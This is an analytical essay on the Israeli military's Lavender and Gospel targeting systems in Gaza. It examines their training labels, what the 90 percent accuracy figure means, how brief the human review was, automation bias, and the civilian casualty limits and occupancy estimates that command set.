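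The data could be wrong as well. According to the Washington Post, an internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language software misunderstood slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell which meaning was intended. It is unclear how much of Lavender's information passed through such software.

### Where people's reasons entered

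People influenced which names Lavender would show analysts partly by choosing the examples used to train it. A source who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whose job is rescue and firefighting. The source did not consider these people militants.

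This affects other people besides the workers. If rescue workers tend to call each other at odd hours, travel to bombed streets and talk often to the police, a program that has learned to treat this pattern as typical of militants will also raise the rating of a volunteer medic or an electrician who shares it. The source made the general point that training Lavender on civilian communication profiles made it more likely to select civilians when the army applied it to everyone else.

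This account comes from one source, and no document supports it. B. recalled that at times the machine brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", as one would expect from such training. But B. attributed this to the army defining an operative more broadly at those times. Both explanations could be true, but B.'s memory does not independently confirm what was in the training data.

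Whoever labelled the program's examples had to choose what "operative" meant. Hamas governed Gaza, so it employed clerks and police officers as well as fighters. One of Abraham's sources asked whether the word covered somebody who helps Hamas without a salary, or who belonged to it years ago and left. That cannot be settled with phone data, because it is a question about how to use a word. Command also changed whom it wanted to find. Before the war, according to the sources, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians around. After 7 October, command reportedly extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank.

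People also set the cut-off and changed it. B. said that on days when the officers had run out of people with high enough ratings, they "attacked at a lower threshold". The list held 37,000 people at its peak, and he said that the numbers changed all the time. The cut-off works differently from the definition of an operative, though he spoke of them almost as if they were one thing. Lowering the cut-off leaves every rating as it was and accepts a weaker resemblance, while changing the examples changes what the program looks for.

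If B. is right, the moving cut-off is close to a real-life version of the change-one-reason test. A man rated just below the cut-off one day could become a potential target the next because officers were short of targets, although he had done nothing new and the army had learned nothing new about him. B. does not say who approved the reductions in the cut-off or how far they went.

### Resemblance and legal status

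The IDF says its procedures allow attacks on people who are identified as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or who directly participate in hostilities. Resemblance to such people is not one of these criteria. A policeman may have all the contacts and habits of a militant and still be a civilian. A militant who never uses a phone is still a lawful target, even if his rating is low.

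Lavender reportedly assesses what role a person plays, which Opinio Juris calls by a military term, "functional characterization". The data can be evidence of that role. Using indirect evidence is reasonable, since intelligence officers have always had to infer membership from a man's associates and movements, and few fighters in a clandestine group reveal their membership. A high rating needn't be conclusive if it only prompts an analyst to look more closely, as the IDF says of its tools.

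B. also defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger could plausibly make a person's judgment worse than a mediocre program's. But to accept it, we would need to know how often analysts made mistakes without Lavender, and there is no published figure. The Washington Post reported an audit that found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been, but that tool did a different task, so the audit doesn't settle the question.

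Human Rights Watch's main objection is that a system that rates a whole population for suspicion and marks everyone above a threshold creates a presumption that those people are targets. Under the laws of war, people are presumed to be civilians. Whether anything reversed the system's presumption depended on what analysts did with the list.

### How the Gospel finds buildings

The Washington Post describes the Gospel as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms, whose estimates feed into one system that analysts can query. Its data includes intercepted communications, satellite images, social media, and signals from drones, F-35 jets and underground seismic monitors. The system produces coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. Targets that pass review go into the "target bank", the military's list of places and people to attack.

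One algorithm learned to recognise a type of fabric in satellite photographs that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. Soldiers could also use image recognition to search years of pictures of farmland for tiny changes that might mean a new tunnel. A former military leader who worked on the systems said they reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

For targets like these, the Gospel's task is easier than Lavender's. A buried rocket launcher is a military object whoever owns the field, and an analyst can check the same photograph for the fabric, whereas a photograph can't show that a man belongs to an armed group.

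But many of the reported targets were not launchers. Opinio Juris summarises the allegation that the Gospel processed large amounts of data to trace fairly junior militants to their family homes. In that case the house is nominated because of the man who lives in it, so if the army is wrong about him, the house is a mistaken target even if the address is correct. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military decision-support systems, also lists bridges and power installations among the objects that the Gospel evaluates, and civilians and fighters may both depend on these. The IDF's definition of a military objective requires that an object make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whether a bridge meets that test can change from one week to the next.

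The so-called power targets depend even more on human choices. Intelligence analysts reportedly said that such places were attacked to turn residents against Hamas. A sensor may show that a building is tall, or that Hamas has an office on one floor, but not that destroying the building would have that effect. If the Gospel nominated these targets, somebody had first decided that they were worth finding.

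Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, according to the Washington Post. This partly answers the complaint that the tools are black boxes, but seeing an intercepted call does not show an analyst how much weight the algorithm gave it. Senior commanders had less information, because the intelligence reports they received did not distinguish findings by software from findings by people. One former senior official doubted that those who prepared the reports knew the difference.

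### What the 10 percent measured

There is no public error rate for the Gospel. The figure usually cited for Lavender is 10 percent. According to Abraham's article, it comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged Lavender to be 90 percent accurate at identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then approved its sweeping use. Ynet relays a similar account from the Guardian, based on the same testimony.

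The staff sampled only people the program had already selected, so their figure measures precision, the share of listed names that were correct. It does not measure how many militants the program missed or what proportion of Gaza's civilians it flagged.

The accuracy figure depends far more on what the staff counted as correct than on how many names they checked. If they checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the margin of error would put the true figure between about 87 and 93 percent. B. described the remaining 10 percent as people who were not in Hamas's military wing, but affiliation with Hamas is a broader category than that. If the checkers counted a police officer on the Hamas payroll as a correct result, their figure included someone who was legally a civilian unless he also fought. The checkers may also have relied on the same intelligence files that were used to train the program,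 in which case they would have repeated some of its mistakes.

Another way to test such a program is to see how many known militants it recognises. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows why this fails when some of the "known" examples are wrong. Suppose a test list has 1,000 names, of which 900 are militants and 100 are civil defence workers, and the program flags 900 of the names. It would score 90 percent whether it flagged every militant and no civil defence workers, or flagged all 100 civil defence workers and missed 100 militants. The paper derives corrections, but using them for Gaza requires estimates of how many labels are wrong and how many militants there are in the population.

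### Two meanings of "90 percent accurate"

The phrase can also mean something very different from precision. The following calculation, which is only an illustration, assumes that Gaza has 1.1 million adults and that 30,000 of them are militants. The IDF says only that Hamas has "tens of thousands".

On the first meaning, 90 percent of the names on the list are correct. If the list has 37,000 names, 3,700 people on it are misidentified.

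On the second meaning, the program correctly classifies 90 percent of militants and 90 percent of everyone else. It then flags 27,000 of the 30,000 militants and a tenth of the other 1,070,000 adults, or 107,000 people. Only about one in five of the 134,000 people on the list is a militant.

| | 90 percent of the list is correct | The program is right about 90 percent of each group |
|---|---|---|
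| People flagged | 37,000 | 134,000 |
| Militants among them | 33,300 | 27,000 |
| Non-militants among them | 3,700 | 107,000 |
| Share who are militants | 90 percent | About 20 percent |

The second result looks strange because both groups have the same error rate, but one group is more than thirty-five times larger. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes the same effect in screening for terrorist plots, where the security expert Bruce Schneier estimated tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat.

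The second meaning does not fit the reported facts. A program with those error rates would have produced a list more than three times as long as the 37,000 that B. called the peak. To flag only 37,000 people while still catching 27,000 militants, it would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred non-militants by mistake, not one in ten. Even if it assessed only the 550,000 men, including all 30,000 militants, it would still flag 79,000. The army could have shortened the list by raising the cut-off, but the program would then flag fewer civilians and miss more militants, so it would no longer be right about 90 percent of each group. The description of the check also points to the first meaning.

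The count of 3,700 is still unreliable. If Gaza had only 30,000 militants, at most 81 percent of a list of 37,000 names could be correct, not 90 percent. Either Gaza had at least 33,300 militants, which is consistent with the IDF's "tens of thousands", or some of the names counted as correct belonged to people with looser ties to Hamas.

The figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when the staff drew their sample. Lowering the cut-off adds people who look less like known militants, and a larger share of them would probably be mistakes. If the list had 25,000 names at the time of the check, 2,500 of them wrong, and a lower cut-off later added 12,000 names, 30 percent of them wrong, the longer list would contain 6,100 errors, or about 16 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rate from one check may not hold for every version of the list.

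B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". A check of whether the name on the list belonged to a Hamas member could easily miss this, because the name would be right but the army would bomb whoever had the phone.

According to Screen Daily, the film *NAZA* says that an error rate of 15 percent is considered acceptable. This is a tolerance, whereas the earlier 10 percent was a measurement, so the two figures do not show that Lavender got worse. It is also unclear whether the 15 percent refers to wrong names, which would mean 5,550 people on a list of 37,000, or to strikes that hit the wrong house or a house from which the target was absent. The film's witnesses describe both kinds of strike. Abraham told Screen Daily that mistakes were not the main issue, and that the film is about civilians whom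 the army killed knowingly. An error rate for names excludes those deaths, because a correctly identified militant counts as a correct name even if the bomb also kills ten members of his family.

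## What the human review consisted of

Lavender's mistakes would have mattered much less if analysts had caught them. But the officers who spoke to Abraham said the review came to involve very little in the first weeks of the war.

### The shortened check

The officer B. gave the most detailed account, which Common Dreams quotes. At first, he said, analysts checked that the machine had not made a mistake. Later they relied on it and confirmed only that the target was a man, which they could do by listening to his voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Once he had confirmed that a marked person was male, the army had permission to bomb him, subject to a separate check on civilian casualties.

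According to Abraham, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to look closely at why the program had chosen somebody or to examine the raw intelligence behind the choice. The software reportedly let analysts click through to the information behind a prediction, so officers may still have been able to check it.

The well-known figure of 20 seconds seems to come from only one officer. The check for sex has wider support. Fortune attributes this account to the officers in general, who said they spent only seconds on a target, mostly confirming that it was a man. A person familiar with the system also told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that at certain times the army required no other corroboration. Neither outlet names its sources, so this person may also have spoken to Abraham, but the Post did its own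 interviews with more than a dozen people.

### What a check for sex can catch

Checking that a target is male makes sense if Hamas's military wing has no women, because any woman on the list must then be a mistake. But the check doesn't catch any of the men who were wrongly marked.

Suppose 3,700 of 37,000 names are wrong and 200 of the wrong names belong to women. Checking that each target is male removes those 200 and leaves 3,500 wrong names on a list of 36,800, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. The check would help more if the program had marked many women by mistake, but a program that learned from examples of male fighters probably marked few.

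B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had passed his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. An analyst listening for a male voice would have caught the error if the target's wife had the phone, but would have approved the son, the brother or the other man. The analyst would also have missed the error if Lavender had wrongly flagged a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name.

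The change-one-reason test shows that, on B.'s account, the shortened review responded only to the target's sex. The analyst would still approve a marked man if he were a baker instead of a militant and his score stayed the same, but would not approve a marked woman.

### The army's account and an attempt to reconcile the two

The IDF told the Guardian that an analyst must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions that the IDF sets itself. On 7 April 2024, its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender (UPI, 2024). In a longer excerpt on Space War, he says that the database is there to aid human analysis, "not to replace it". He adds that commanders then decide separately whether to attack, so that every target needs the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field commander.

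In Opinio Juris later that month, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the accounts. He thought the IDF had correctly described what the tools were designed to do and how targeting was supposed to work, while the anonymous officers had described what happened in practice. In his view, the IDF had come to validate people as targets with a tool meant for finding people worth investigating. He also noticed that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure in its reply.

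Elliott supported this with the IDF's figures for the first 100 hours of the air campaign, when Israel dropped 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets, or 36 targets an hour. He guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, and found it implausible that they could review targets carefully at that speed. On his numbers, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but about fifty times longer than B. took. The figures also include places the army had validated before the war, such as known rocket sites, so they are evidence of general haste but not of how long an analyst spent on each name.

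Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments that an army in large-scale combat cannot always have a lawyer review every target file, that urgent strikes need shorter procedures, and that Elliott had accepted anonymous testimony uncritically. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October, so few of the early targets could have been urgent enough to excuse the haste. He answered the point about urgency better than the one about the testimony, which he had mostly taken at face value.

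*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further than Cox and calls the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". It argues that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. It cites the Washington Post investigation, which reported that vetting a recommended target took between three minutes and five hours. But the investigation also includes a statement that analysts at times had to confirm only that the target was male. The investigation is therefore better evidence that practice varied than that the short checks never happened.

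### Period, unit, rank and stage

Much of the conflict disappears if the witnesses were describing different parts of the same war.

B. describes one change over time, and the Post reported another. Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that it reduced this to one at the start of the war. One person who knew the system thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

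Review also differed between units. The range of three minutes to five hours applied to the "target factory", where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock. An intelligence officer said that in the Gaza division, poorly trained soldiers had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David had volunteered for a surveillance unit that did not produce targets before the war. The army then had the unit produce targets, and the people it had been watching became possible targets, including many with no part in Hamas's military operations. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he said. David does not describe a 20-second check, but his account makes it more plausible that a unit new to targeting worked differently from a specialised one.

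The target's rank probably also affected how long the review took. Fortune reports that officers spent only seconds on each name because the list was long and most of the people on it mattered little. Another of Abraham's sources defended brief reviews for suspected junior militants because he thought they were not worth the manpower. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said. A battalion commander may well have received the five hours of review, though none of the witnesses says how long the review took for each rank.

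The accounts may also concern different stages of approval. B. described one analyst's check of one person, while Shoshani described a process that continued with a commander. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says that supervising lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the machine had proposed. But a later stage corrects a mistaken identity only if someone at that stage checks the identity again. If a man is listed as a militant in the file, a lawyer can decide whether it would be lawful to bomb a militant in that building without learning that the label came from a rating. This is a real possibility because, according to the Post, reports to senior commanders did not separate algorithmic from human findings.

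None of the four explanations resolves the disagreement over what the army required. The IDF says its directives require an independent examination of every target. Abraham's sources say that in the early weeks the army required no thorough examination of the men on Lavender's list. If both are right about what they knew, someone with authority relaxed the directive, and the IDF has not acknowledged it.

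### When a review is a real decision

An analyst who approves a target makes a real decision if the analyst has information that the machine lacks, time to use it and the authority to refuse, and if analysts do sometimes refuse.

An analyst with no information beyond the machine's output can only repeat it. The added information may be a fact from another source or an understanding of the same data that the program lacks, such as knowing that a suspicious chat group belongs to a football club. Refusals are evidence that the other conditions hold. If analysts approve thousands of names from a program known to make mistakes and never reject one, they probably have no real authority to refuse.

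However, a high rate of refusal shows human control only if analysts tend to refuse when the machine is wrong. An analyst could reject one name in ten at random. People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

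**Information.** The pre-war rule on human-derived intelligence met this condition fairly well, because it required analysts to look for evidence beyond Lavender's prediction. One piece of such evidence is better than none, but hearing a voice on the phone adds almost no information. The Post describes a more elaborate check, in which soldiers obtained live photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had corroborated that these people were still active members.

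The Lieber Institute analysis, which relies on Abraham's reporting, dates the 37,000 names to the first six weeks after 7 October. Checking all of them would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 hours at an hour each. The table adds the shortest and longest times the Post reported, and assumes analysts worked 12 hours a day for 42 days.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Analysts needed |
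|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Fewer than 1 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | About 4 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About 73 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | About 367 |

One person working five hours a day could have done all the 20-second checks. Spending five hours on each name would have required more people than the whole target factory had, but spending an hour on each would have required only a quarter of its 300 soldiers. Those soldiers had other work, including the Gospel's targets, and some may not have been analysts. It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 names anybody reviewed. Even so, these totals suggest that the army could have spent more than a few seconds on each name by assigning more people to the checks or approving fewer names.

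B.'s account also suggests that he spent little time on each target because the army required so little checking, not because he had too many names to get through. If "dozens" means 50, his checks took about 17 minutes a day, though other duties may have filled the rest of his shift, or strike planners may have wanted each name at once.

If every target needs an intelligence officer's approval, as Shoshani said, the officer must have the authority to withhold it. B. could evidently do so when the target was a woman, but it is less clear what would have happened if he had refused to approve a man because the evidence looked weak. Former military leaders told the Post that Unit 8200 had once encouraged junior analysts to take warnings directly to senior commanders, and that its emphasis on technology had weakened this practice. The unit had also removed several leaders whom it considered resistant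 to AI. David said his commander felt he had to show some success to keep the support of the military leadership. These pressures would have made analysts more hesitant to refuse a target, even though they still had the formal power to do so.

As a military lawyer, Cox took part in thousands of target reviews. He very often raised concerns that others would have missed, and several times he prevented a strike that he believed would have killed civilians. Israeli defence sources reported hundreds of rejections for Gaza, but these concerned proportionality and hostages, so they do not show that reviewers were catching civilians whom Lavender had mistaken for militants. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, a review that caught only half of the mistakes would have rejected 1,850 people for that reason alone. Nobody has published the number of people rejected for being misidentified, but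 if B. described the shortened check accurately, it was close to zero for men.

The review therefore met these conditions to very different degrees. B., by his own account, did not make a real decision, but an analyst who spent hours on a target and needed a second source could have made one.

### Automation bias

Better conditions might not have been enough, because even people with time and information are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. They may fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission) or follow advice that is wrong (an error of commission). An analyst would make the second kind of error by approving a shopkeeper as a target because Lavender had wrongly marked him.

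Accuracy can make the problem worse, because a reviewer who has just seen nine correct names has less reason to check the tenth carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Kahn and colleagues tested the bias on 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the picture obscured.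 In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These shares include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but they did not test the cause, and the two groups took part three years apart.

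The result gives some support to the IDF's confidence in trained analysts, but the cadets had two advantages that B. lacked. They committed to an answer before hearing the machine's, and they had a picture that could show the machine was wrong. B. saw only names that Lavender had already marked, and hearing a male voice could not show that Lavender had marked the wrong man.

Cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst (6.1 percent) as for an algorithm (6.5 percent), so an army could have a similar problem with a list that people had drawn up. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, and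 the cadets could not have known this. Officers who heard that Lavender had passed a check at 90 percent were in a similar position if that figure measured the wrong thing.

### Deferring by habit and deferring by rule

An analyst shows automation bias by deferring to the machine out of habit when the rules call for an independent check. An analyst who defers because superiors have said that deferring is enough would approve the same names without showing that bias. Kahn and colleagues also make this distinction, writing that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision high in the organisation and not the operator's psychology.

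The remedies also differ. Training, or requiring analysts to record their own judgement before seeing the rating, might reduce automation bias, but neither would help much with a rule that a male voice is enough to approve a target. An analyst with no automation bias could follow that rule and still approve a civil defence worker as a target.

Most of the testimony describes a rule about how much checking was required. Abraham reports a sweeping approval and no requirement to look further, and the Post's sources describe what corroboration the army required. The officer who said there was no time to incriminate every target knew that the machine made mistakes and was willing "to live with it", so he did not trust it too much. He was judging what losses were acceptable, and a better-trained analyst might have made the same judgement.

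Habit could still have played a part. B. said that "at some point we relied on the automatic system", which might describe an order or a gradual change in practice. A permissive rule also gives people little reason to stay alert. If the IDF is right that its directives never changed, analysts who checked only for a male voice were breaking them, and the cause must have been habit, pressure from local commanders or poor supervision. According to Abraham's sources, however, the army had told analysts that this check was enough.

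## Civilian casualty limits set by command

B. told Abraham that his approval of a target was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". This compared the number of civilians the strike would probably kill with the number command allowed for that kind of target. If the check on the man's identity was as thin as B. said, this comparison was the main thing that could stop the strike.

### The order of 7 October 2023

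*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024, New York Times) reported that Israel's military leadership issued a new order at 1 p.m. on the day of the Hamas attack. The order allowed mid-ranking officers to strike militants of any rank and thousands of minor military sites, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Officers needed a senior commander's authorisation only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school.

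Israeli protocols have four levels of permitted risk to civilians. Level Zero allows none, Level One allows up to five deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. The order made Level Three the standard. A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership believed Israel's existence was under threat and feared an invasion from Lebanon.

This order is better documented than most of what the anonymous officers have described. The reporters reviewed dozens of military records, interviewed more than 25 people who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and checked the orders with officers who knew their content. The IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said they remained lawful. Eight months earlier, two of Abraham's sources had given limits of 15 and 20 for junior militants. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers'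 testimony, put the figure at about 15, according to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald. These numbers are compatible, since an officer with authority to risk 20 lives could have told his unit to stop at 15.

### Before the war and after the first weeks

In earlier Gaza wars, Kingsley writes, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but only rarely ten or more. Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. Abraham's sources said that the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking militants. The accounts differ in detail, but under any of them a strike expected to kill 15 civilians along with one low-ranking militant would have been extraordinary.

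Such a limit would also have been extraordinary in the American campaign against Islamic State. Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run that campaign, as saying that the permitted number of civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command.

| Period | Reported limit | Reported by |
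|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Often none, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike | Kingsley |
| 8 to 10 October | Also 500 a day across all strikes | Kingsley |
| First week | 15 for a junior militant | B., in Abraham |
| After about a week | 5 for a junior militant, later raised again | B., in Abraham |
| From 5 November | Special permission above 10 for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to troops | Kingsley |
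| By late January 2024 | Special permission above 10 for nearly all targets except the most senior commanders | Kingsley |

Only B. described the drop to five. Another of Abraham's sources, A., remembered a limit of 20 for most of the time he served. B.'s unit may have had stricter instructions for a while, or one of them may have misremembered.

Command issued the daily limit at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October and removed it two days later. Military officials described it as a precaution to restrain the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The limit could have been a serious restraint. At 20 expected deaths each, 25 strikes would have used up the day's allowance of 500. The IDF says it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or about 860 a day. At that rate, the limit would have allowed an average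 of 0.6 expected deaths per target. Unless most of those targets had no civilians near them, the limit would have forced the air force to slow down.

The limit for a single strike was a maximum, and most strikes killed far fewer people. Rachel Szor, who co-directed *NAZA*, told Screen Daily that an army with 40,000 targets and permission to kill 20 civilians with each would destroy the whole place. Her figures imply up to 800,000 deaths, more than a third of Gaza's population. The health ministry counted just over 15,000 dead in the first two months, including militants. At 20 deaths per strike, about 750 strikes would have killed that many, and Israel hit several times as many targets in the first four days. Very deadly strikes were still unusually common. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost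 five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

### Senior commanders

The limits were much higher for strikes on senior commanders. One of Abraham's sources said "we had a calculation" that set one number for a brigade commander and another for a battalion commander. A source said the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to assassinate Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October. A paramedic at the site counted between 50 and 70 casualties on the first day, and residents spent five days digging people out. B. recalled a strike on a battalion commander in December in which "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

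Four officers who helped choose targets told the Times that command occasionally permitted strikes endangering more than 100 civilians in order to target a handful of Hamas leaders. Three of the officers named Ibrahim Biari as one of these leaders. Israel killed him in late October in an attack that Airwars estimates killed at least 125 other people. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, which draws on 15 officers from military intelligence and the security service Shin Bet, also describes authorised civilian death tolls in the hundreds. It says the military kept American officials informed of the expected figures.

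According to Israel National News' *IDF refutes Naza's claims* (2026), the IDF denies that its procedures automatically approve a strike if the expected deaths are within a preset limit, for example 20 for a junior target and 200 for a senior commander. It also denies ever approving a strike that it expected to kill 500 civilians or anything close to that.

The denial of automatic approval is more convincing for strikes on senior commanders. In Kingsley's account, senior generals or sometimes political leaders had to approve each strike that endangered more than 100 people, so someone with authority considered whether killing that particular man was worth it. For strikes on junior militants, a mid-ranking officer could risk 20 lives without asking anyone. A witness in the film says of that number, "Twenty Naza became a benchmark," as quoted in a review by The National (2026).

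### How officers estimated the deaths

A limit on expected deaths depends on someone's estimate of who is in the building. The most careful method was to hack the target's phone and listen to the people around him. Officers could also try to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told the Times that there was often no time for this, particularly when the target was a low-ranking militant early in the war.

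Officers routinely used a simple model instead, according to 17 soldiers and officials. The military estimated how many working phones were in each of Gaza's 620 blocks, compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels, and so arrived at the share of residents who had stayed. It then assumed that every building in the block had emptied at the same rate:

expected occupants = pre-war residents of the building × share of the block's residents still there

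If half of a block's residents had left, the model's estimate for a house that normally had ten people would be five. Abraham's sources described the same calculation in the full text republished by Green Social Thought, and said it sometimes produced fractions of a person. They also said the army generally attacked junior militants with unguided bombs that brought down the entire house, so everyone inside counted towards the expected deaths.

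One soldier told the Post about a version of the software that marked buildings with traffic-light colors, which his unit used in a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. A building showed green if its estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. Because the limit was a percentage, it allowed more people to be inside larger buildings. A block of flats that normally has 200 residents would show green with 50 people inside, while a house for eight would not show green with four. Other people told the Post that the software also counted people in drone footage, so some estimates were probably better than the ones this soldier described.

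### How the estimates could fail

The phone count missed people whose batteries had died and children too young to have a phone. Power cuts and network failures made whole neighbourhoods look emptier than they were. These errors all lower the estimate, which makes a strike easier to approve.

Displaced people also crowd together. On 16 November 2023 a strike hit the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The IDF said it had been aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, but two brothers who survived said 52 were sheltering on the bottom two floors when it was hit. Because the neighbourhood was largely deserted, the Times judged that the model would have shown only a handful of civilians. If a quarter of the residents had stayed, the formula would have given four, which is within every limit in the table except zero. The brothers' figure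 of 52 is more than twice the highest standard limit. They counted at least 42 dead.

Even a correct average for the neighbourhood can mislead about one house, because families tend to leave or stay together. If half the people on a block have left, a house where ten people lived probably holds either all ten or nobody, so the model's estimate of five is wrong either way. When a tracking tool has just signalled that the father is home, ten is the better guess. Under a limit of five, an officer relying on the model's estimate would approve a strike that the true number should have ruled out.

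Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

From November, senior officers in US special operations repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts asked for more drone surveillance, but according to internal assessments, little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. The military could have tested the model by counting the dead after strikes and comparing the totals with the model's estimates, but eleven officers said it rarely tried to. Abraham's sources said it had dropped such checks altogether for strikes on junior militants. The IDF now says it examines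 the results of its strikes, and that this has led to investigations of hundreds of incidents. Both accounts could be true, because investigating a strike that went badly wrong does not show how accurate the estimates were for ordinary strikes.

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* considers how the IDF might defend the model. Better information may have been impossible to get in the first days, and a rough estimate is better than none. Statistics can also be more accurate than intelligence reports. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had said 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But only those records confirmed the estimate, and Israel collected little evidence that could have tested its model in the same way. Just Security also doubts that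 better information was impossible to get, because drones watched all of Gaza around the clock and could have checked most houses before a strike.

### The limit as a rule

Under the reported limit, a strike may go ahead if the number of civilian deaths officers expect is no greater than the number command allows for that class of target.

A proportionality judgment also starts from *E*, but compares it with the military advantage expected from the particular attack. The target's class is only a rough substitute for that advantage. A scale that rises with rank is partly reasonable, since killing a brigade commander will usually help a campaign more than killing a private, but the rule ignores differences in advantage between targets of the same class.

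Suppose officers are considering strikes on two junior members of Hamas's military wing. The men hold the same rank, both are at home, and the officers expect each strike to kill 14 civilians. One man is the only trained gunner in an anti-tank team that is due to ambush a column of soldiers at dawn. The other guarded an ammunition depot until the army destroyed it a month ago, and he has had no orders since.

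A limit of 20 permits both strikes, and a limit of ten forbids both. No limit can separate the two men, because they differ only in the military value of killing them, which the rule ignores. A commander who weighed each attack could approve the strike on the gunner, whose death might save a dozen soldiers, and refuse to kill 14 people to get an idle guard. A stricter commander might refuse both. Proportionality requires the commander to consider the difference in military value, but it does not dictate whether to strike the gunner.

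Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, said in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) that 15 civilian deaths could be proportionate on some occasions and definitely not on others. She said an army therefore cannot set one number for a category of targets and assume that every strike in that category is lawful.

The rule also treats all expected death tolls below the limit the same. A limit of 20 gives nobody a reason to wait until the gunner leaves the house, even if waiting would reduce the expected deaths from 14 to one.

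### The case for the limit as a safeguard

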